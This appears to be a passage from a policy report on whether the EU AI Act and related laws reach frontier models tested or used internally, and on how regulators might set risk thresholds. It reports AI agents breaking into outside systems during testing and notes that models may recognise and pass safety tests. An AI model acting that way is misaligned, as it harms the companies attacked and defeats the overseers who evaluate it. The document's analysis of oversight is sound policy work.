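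The Commission's case for acting is strongest when the model being tested is an early version of one that is later released. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the guidelines treat everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as part of one lifecycle and "never a new model". The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January 2026 would probably qualify, since Anthropic released the finished model the following month.

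The provider could answer that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release even if a release follows. That would protect it from a fine for the test itself. Once the model is on the market, however, the provider must assess its risks, and an assessment that ignored a known break-in would be hard to defend. The two readings therefore differ mainly on whether the Commission can act before the release. The Commission needs evidence of a breach to order an interim measure. If the provider's reading is right, poor risk management during testing is not a breach, so the Commission cannot keep the model off the market on that ground.

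Companies and officials could also disagree about whether two versions are the same model. The guidelines suggest that versions from the same main training run share one lifecycle. The case for treating them as the same model is much weaker if the company trained the released version from scratch and reused only ideas from the earlier one.

For a model that does AI research, the Commission would need Pistillo's argument from internal use. That argument has a territorial limit, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use "in the Union". If engineers in Dublin or Paris used the model, the Commission could argue that this was use in the Union. If only staff in San Francisco used it, the Commission would have to rely on the clause about output, for example if the company sent research results to its European offices. A company might avoid both arguments by keeping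 the model and its results away from staff in Europe.

Recital 97 removes the duties for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the guidelines count some internal processes as placing a model on the market. AI research that produces the next commercial model could be essential to a product, but a company might reply that its current products work without it. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Supporters of EU reach can read this as overriding the exception, while opponents can answer that no obligation is "relevant" to a model outside the Act.

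Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Pistillo contrasts scientific research with research to improve products, and takes guidance from the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model built to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one that speeds up a company's training would not.

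Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as research. Even under a definition this broad, a general model that also writes product code would probably fail the "sole purpose" test. A model built only to test new learning methods is a closer case, since the company may later use those methods in a product.

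A developer that neither supplies its model in the EU nor uses it there is not a provider under the Act on either reading, even if the model attacks a European hospital. The Commission could write to the developer, but could not lawfully fine it for refusing to answer.

If the model reaches the EU in another company's product, however, it counts as placed on the EU market and its developer is the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the product becomes the provider instead. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would also normally count as placing the model on the EU market. It is still arguable whether a developer can exclude EU use just by saying so in its terms of use, or must do more, such as blocking European users.

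### Computer crime, NIS2 and product liability

Testing covered by the research exemption is still subject to other laws, because Article 2(8) requires it to follow "applicable Union law". Zhang argues that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face would have committed several crimes.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional, unauthorised access to a system where the offender breaks through a security measure. It also requires them to have jurisdiction over attacks on systems in their territory, even if the attacker is abroad. The directive could therefore cover events that the AI Act does not, including an attack by a model whose developer does no business in the EU.

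Intent would be hard to prove. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company meant to break in or, in countries such as Germany, foresaw a break-in as possible and accepted it. Staff who ignored a warning may have been careless without accepting that their agents would attack another company. The directive also makes companies liable when poor supervision allows a person under their authority to commit an offence for their benefit, but an AI agent does not count as a "person" under that rule either.

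The NIS2 Directive mainly requires the victim of a cyberattack to secure its systems and report the attack. It could also apply to an AI company whose services count as cloud computing in the EU, and a national authority might then examine the security of the company's networks. That would help keep the model isolated but would not give the authority power over the model.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damage to private property or lost personal data, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would again raise the dispute over internal use. Gori told Soares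 that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the harm, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it.

A hacked company could still sue for negligence under national law, which under EU rules is normally the law of the country where the damage occurred. It would have to prove fault and causation, with most of the evidence in the developer's records. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in certain cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after the agent incidents, including rules on harm during testing.

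### What a court or an amendment would have to decide

The question could reach the EU courts if a provider challenged a fine or another binding decision. The judges would have to decide whether "before they are placed on the market" covers models that nobody intends to release, whether internal use can count as placing on the market, and how much legal weight to give Recital 97. They might not answer any of these questions if the Commission based its case on a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission would be more likely to win a first case that way, but the law on unreleased models would remain uncertain.

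The EU could settle the matter more directly by amending Article 2(1) to cover "putting into service" for models as well as systems. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) points to California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The EU amendment would cover internal use in Dublin but not a test in California.

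To cover that test, the duty would have to apply to the company instead of the individual model. The EU could require any company that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU to manage the risks of every model it trains above the compute threshold, including those it never releases. Zhang suggests a similar category, the "quasi-provider", whose duties during training and testing would include monitoring a model's reasoning, isolating networks and reporting cyber incidents.

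A company-based duty would not affect most university research, and companies would find it harder to avoid by keeping a model in-house. It would also cover work done entirely outside the EU, which the American government would probably oppose. The Commission can revise its guidelines by itself, but only the Parliament and the Council can extend the Act to include such a duty.

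## Choosing the level of risk at which a regulator should act

Even where the Commission clearly has power over a model, it has to decide how likely a disaster must be before it steps in. Acting on every suspicion would needlessly deprive hospitals and businesses of useful models, but if the Commission waits for certainty, it may not act until the disaster has happened.

### When a measure is worth its cost

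Suppose p is the probability that a model causes a disaster within a year, and L is the loss if it does. The expected loss is then p × L. If a measure costs C and removes a share e of the expected loss, it pays for itself on average when:

p > C / (e × L)

In an invented example, withdrawing a model from the EU market costs €2 billion in lost services, a disaster would cost €500 billion (L), and withdrawal halves the expected loss. Withdrawal is then worth its cost when the probability of disaster, p, is above 2 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.8%. Setting L means putting a price on deaths as well as damage, which requires a moral judgement.

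Suppose that expert estimates of p run from 0.1% to 5%. Withdrawal costs €1.75 billion more than it saves if the lowest estimate is right, and saves €10.5 billion more than it costs if the highest is right. If the regulator averages the estimates, the decision depends on which average it uses. Withdrawal is justified at the midpoint of the range, 2.55%, but not quite at the geometric mean, 0.7%, which forecasters often use for estimates that differ by large factors. The midpoint would be the right choice if the two extremes were equally likely to be true, but nobody knows whether they are.

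The estimate of e can matter as much as the estimate of p. An attacker abroad could still use a closed model after it left the EU market. If withdrawal removed only a tenth of the expected loss, p would have to exceed 4%. For an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded, withdrawal might remove only 1% of the expected loss, and p would have to exceed 40%.

### False alarms

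Officials estimate p partly from tests, which are sometimes wrong. If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test is right 90% of the time for both dangerous and safe models, it flags 18 of the dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, about 16%, are dangerous, so an official who recalled every flagged model would mostly be recalling safe ones.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and 10 of the 98 safe ones, so about 62% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. However, nearly four of the original 20 dangerous models would pass at least one test. In practice the errors may not be independent, because both tests could wrongly flag the same harmless behaviour, and a model that recognises tests could pass both.

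These figures support measures that become stricter as the evidence improves. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing the disaster within a year and a safe model has no chance of causing it. Before any test, p is 2% of 5%, or 0.1%. It rises to 0.78% after one flag and 3.1% after two. The costs and effects in the table are again invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of expected loss removed | Pays when p is above | Evidence needed |
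|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | €1 million | 1% | 0.02% | No test result |
| Evaluation | €20 million | 5% | 0.08% | No test result |
| Better safeguards | €300 million | 30% | 0.2% | One flag |
| Withdrawal | €2 billion | 50% | 0.8% | Two flags |

A request for information prevents nothing by itself. Its 1% stands for the harm that later measures prevent because of the answers.

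The 0.8% threshold for withdrawal is too low if better safeguards are also an option. Withdrawal costs €1.7 billion more than safeguards and removes only another 20% of the expected loss, so it is the better choice only when p is above 1.7%. Two flags are enough to reach this higher threshold too. The Commission's powers increase in severity in roughly this way, although Article 93 sets an express evidence test for safeguards but not for market removal.

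### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Nobody can undo a pandemic or recall published model weights, so a regulator has a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But evidence usually improves with time, and a ban based on weak evidence may turn out to have been pointless. A ban could also do lasting harm, for example if it led a developer to leave the European market for good.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so p is 1%, and a three-month evaluation would show whether it is. Assume also that the costs of withdrawal and the risk of disaster are spread evenly over the year.

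| Choice | Average net benefit |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the model for the whole year | €0.5 billion |
| Leave it on sale during the evaluation and withdraw it if it is dangerous | €1.6 billion |
| Withdraw it during the evaluation and let it return if it is safe | €1.7 billion |

Both choices that use the evaluation are much better than an immediate year-long withdrawal. Whether to keep the model off the market in the meantime is a close call. If the chance of danger were 10% instead of 20%, leaving the model on sale would be better, at €0.8 billion against €0.6 billion.

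The answer changes if the developer is about to publish the weights. Withdrawing the model achieves almost nothing once people have copies, so the benefit of evaluating it after release falls close to zero. Holding the release for three months keeps both options open. The Commission could try to impose this delay with an interim measure, but only if the evidence already pointed to a breach.

### The precautionary principle

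EU law relies on the precautionary principle for uncertain dangers and sets no general probability at which officials may act. The EU treaties prescribe the principle only for environmental policy, but institutions apply it more widely. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials first identify a possible harm and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If the evaluation leaves the risk uncertain, the decision whether to act is political, because science cannot determine how much risk a society should accept.

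Under the communication, officials should not decide against acting just because they lack proof that a product causes harm or an estimate of how likely the harm is. They should take account of a minority scientific view if those who hold it are credible. They can respond by funding research or warning the public instead of imposing a ban. A precautionary measure should be open to revision, but it has no fixed end date and stays in place as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high.

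The communication mainly concerns the environment and the health of people, animals and plants. A model that helps someone make a pathogen clearly fits that description, but one that helps someone hack into a bank does not. However, signatories of the Code of Practice recognise the principle's role for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

### The Pfizer judgment

The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to pig and poultry feed to make the animals grow faster. Denmark banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to people, which would make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the ban unjustified. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, but the committee replied that it contained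 nothing new. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the withdrawal in court.

On 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, ruled against it. The court held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, finds that the judges were fairly strict about procedure, requiring expert advice that was excellent, independent and transparent, but gave the institutions more freedom in deciding how much risk was acceptable and would intervene only over a manifest error.

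The court also let the Council depart from its own committee's conclusion, though an institution that does so must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion it rejects. As Segnana points out, scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate. The Council's case was helped by the nature of antibiotic resistance, which the court called "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". The judges accepted that the EU could protect medicines that doctors still rarely used.

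An AI case could be decided on the same distinction between incomplete evidence and conjecture. The UK institute's network test, together with a repeatable way to bypass the model's safeguards, would be more than a hypothesis. A forecast not tied to a particular model would probably be too speculative, as it would be for a qualified alert. If the scientific panel thought a model safe, the Commission could still disagree, but it would have to answer the panel's reasons on scientific grounds.

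In *Pfizer*, the Council already had the power to withdraw the antibiotic's authorisation, and the precautionary principle affected how it could use that power. The principle would not give the Commission a power over unreleased models if the AI Act did not.

Later cases suggest numbers can matter a good deal. In 2007, in a case brought by Sweden, the same court annulled the EU's authorisation of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because a study had found a worker's exposure above the agreed safe level. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that EU judges have followed a quantitative-threshold approach. AI regulators have no agreed safe level to apply, so they would have to defend their whole assessment of the risk.

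### Proportionality and the burden of proof

Proportionality applies to every measure, precautionary or not. A measure must be able to reduce the risk, must be the least restrictive of the equally effective options, and must not impose burdens out of proportion to its aim. If limiting a model to vetted customers would protect people just as well as withdrawing it would, the European Commission has to choose the limit. But the Commission acknowledges that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. It also requires comparing the costs of acting with those of not acting, much as the formula does, while giving public health more weight than economic interests.

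A regulator must also apply its threshold consistently. If the Commission restricted an American model after a failed test but left a French one with the same result on the market, the American company would have a strong complaint.

Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives have to show that a product is safe before selling it, while for most other products someone else has to show that it is dangerous. According to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex, officials can shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case but not for all products. The AI Act does not require approval before release, but the Commission can ask a provider for evidence that its safeguards work. A provider that has none would find it harder to argue that a restriction was unnecessary.

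### Why aviation's numbers are hard to copy

Engineers check that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, because flying a billion hours to test it would be impossible. If each of two independent control systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. The calculation depends on good failure records and on the two systems not failing for the same reason.

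Frontier AI lacks both independent backups and adequate records of past performance. A second copy of a model is not an independent backup, because a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat the other's. Testing alone cannot replace the missing records. Showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. A limit of one in 1,000 would take only about 3,000, but the trials would have to resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for situations that the testers missed.

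Koessler and colleagues add that neither companies nor governments can estimate the risk well on their own. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might want to misuse those models and which targets are vulnerable.

Limits on acceptable risk also vary in older industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion a year, for certain fixed installations in Switzerland. The British limit is 100,000 times higher. The area a limit covers matters too. American nuclear regulators count the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, but for an AI model the relevant area could be the whole world.

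The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) method from these industries might transfer more easily. It sets an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a lower limit, below which nothing more is necessary. Between these limits, the company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This puts the burden on the company in doubtful cases, but critics call the method vague and say it can encourage excessive caution.

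At an OECD and UK AI Security Institute workshop during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, some participants objected to copying risk limits from nuclear power and aviation because AI is new and has many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for perfect data, but the comparison is imperfect. The first full American study of the probability of reactor accidents appeared in 1975, about 18 years after the country's first large nuclear power station opened, and a reactor's basic design did not change every few months.

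### The OECD's expert survey

The OECD has tested how much experts agree on thresholds for advanced AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers 166 experts gave to 98 statements in September and October 2024, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
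| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should pause development if its model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out release | 0.00 |
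| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

A red line here is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts therefore supported a firm response to some abilities, but they had no collective view on an automatic ban based on estimated risk, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating it. They favoured the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) approach somewhat more, at 0.90.

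Private-sector participants were less supportive of some forms of oversight than the others were. They slightly opposed using compute to choose models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Both groups agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, but private-sector participants agreed less strongly (0.50, compared with 1.33).

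A separate public consultation drew only 45 participants. Of these, 26 wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, while three thought compute thresholds were enough on their own. One participant objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

The survey is better evidence of what specialists thought than of what would work. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and only about 115 answered the later questions. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The respondents answered before most of the capability jumps and all of the agent attacks of 2026, which could have changed some of their minds.

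### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

Supporters of fixed limits want officials to agree on them before a particular company's profits are at stake. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends that governments adopt interim limits now and revise them as the science improves. It would first state the limits in words, such as the ability to help make pathogens, and turn them into numbers where possible. It points out that radiology and food safety have similarly used expert consensus where data were scarce.

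*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) goes further and proposes that a public authority choose an acceptable failure probability and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate whether the AI system's failure probability stays below that limit, without access to the system's inner workings. Separating these two steps is attractive because engineers would no longer have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

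The method suits a car's braking system better than a frontier model. It measures failures under random disturbances but not under deliberate attacks, which are central to the risk from misuse. It also depends on the authority having specified the right behaviour. The software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 largely did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. A misaligned model could likewise pass a test that measures the wrong behaviour.

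A more basic weakness of a fixed limit on p is that a company can defend a number on whichever side of the limit it prefers if honest estimates run from 0.1% to 5%. A fixed limit on a specific ability is easier to enforce, but the ability may be less dangerous in a closed model with good safeguards than in one that anyone can download.

Case-by-case judgement can take such differences into account. Officials could ask who has access to the model, whether defenders have patched the flaws it exploits and what Europe would lose without the model. The Commission's communication describes a similar method, and the courts know how to review it. This approach also gives companies no single number to design around.

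The flexibility of case-by-case judgement makes it vulnerable to pressure. A company can claim that every model is a special case, and a foreign government can threaten tariffs while officials deliberate. With a fixed rule, the Commission could at least say that it had made the decision earlier and for everyone. A small evaluation team also can't fully investigate every model from more than 30 providers. Case-by-case judgement therefore works best for the few models that a simpler test has already picked out.

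### Limits that depend on proven safeguards

Another approach is to let a developer cross a capability limit only if it can show that its safeguards are good enough. The developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Developers' own frameworks already link capabilities to safeguards, but under this approach a regulator or independent assessor would judge the evidence.

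With a capability threshold, officials would not have to estimate how many terrorists might attempt an attack. They could ask a narrower question, such as whether skilled testers with 1,000 hours could get useful weapons advice out of the model. The company, which knows the model best and profits from it, would pay for the testing. In the OECD survey, experts strongly agreed that crossing a capability threshold should lead to additional safeguards (1.23), and supported a pause if a company could not provide adequate ones (0.83).

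They also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate at each level (1.13), and this is the main difficulty. Testers who find no way past a safeguard in 1,000 hours might still find one with more time. Safeguards that work on the provider's servers are also little evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because its users can remove them. A strict standard could in effect ban the most capable open models, including useful ones, while a lax one would approve models just because testers had not found a way past their safeguards. A general requirement to prove safety before release would also need a change to the AI Act.

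### Should resilience come first?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that regulators should focus on restricting models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should treat AI more like earlier general-purpose technologies than like a new kind of mind. They would address catastrophic risk through resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and absorb harm from any source. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal.

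They also object to relying on the probability p, because nobody can calculate it from past cases as an insurer would. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their conclusion that probabilities of AI risk lack a meaningful foundation and are a poor basis for policy. They prefer better monitoring, research into risks that arise when people use AI, and interventions that help however the technology develops.

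Resilience has an advantage over a recall because it also protects against models that the EU cannot reach. A hospital with tested backups can recover whether the attacker used a closed American model, a downloaded Chinese one or no AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order without knowing which chatbot the customer used. Restrictions can also weaken society's defences if they leave everyone dependent on a few developers or take useful tools away from security staff.

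In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan object to exceptional measures on three grounds. Stephen Downes, an education researcher who does not really agree with them, quotes them as saying that such measures tend to rely on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, and "bypass normal processes of governance." The third objection applies only weakly to the AI Act, which went through the normal legislative process and lets companies go to court. The first is more serious, but waiting for demonstrated harm would be a poor rule for pandemics.

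An official who declines to estimate a probability must still decide whether to leave a model on the market. With the invented figures above, leaving it there means acting as if p were below 0.8%. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the estimate may be weak, which is a better reason to start with inexpensive measures that would be useful across the whole range of plausible probabilities than to rule out restrictions.

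The disagreement is partly about time. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, which would leave room to build defences. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Models' progress in the UK institute's network tests between April and December 2026 suggests that there may be less time. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that success in a test does not mean widespread use, since organisations adopt new technology slowly. Slow adoption would be less reassuring if, as the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues, attackers can use AI more freely than defenders.
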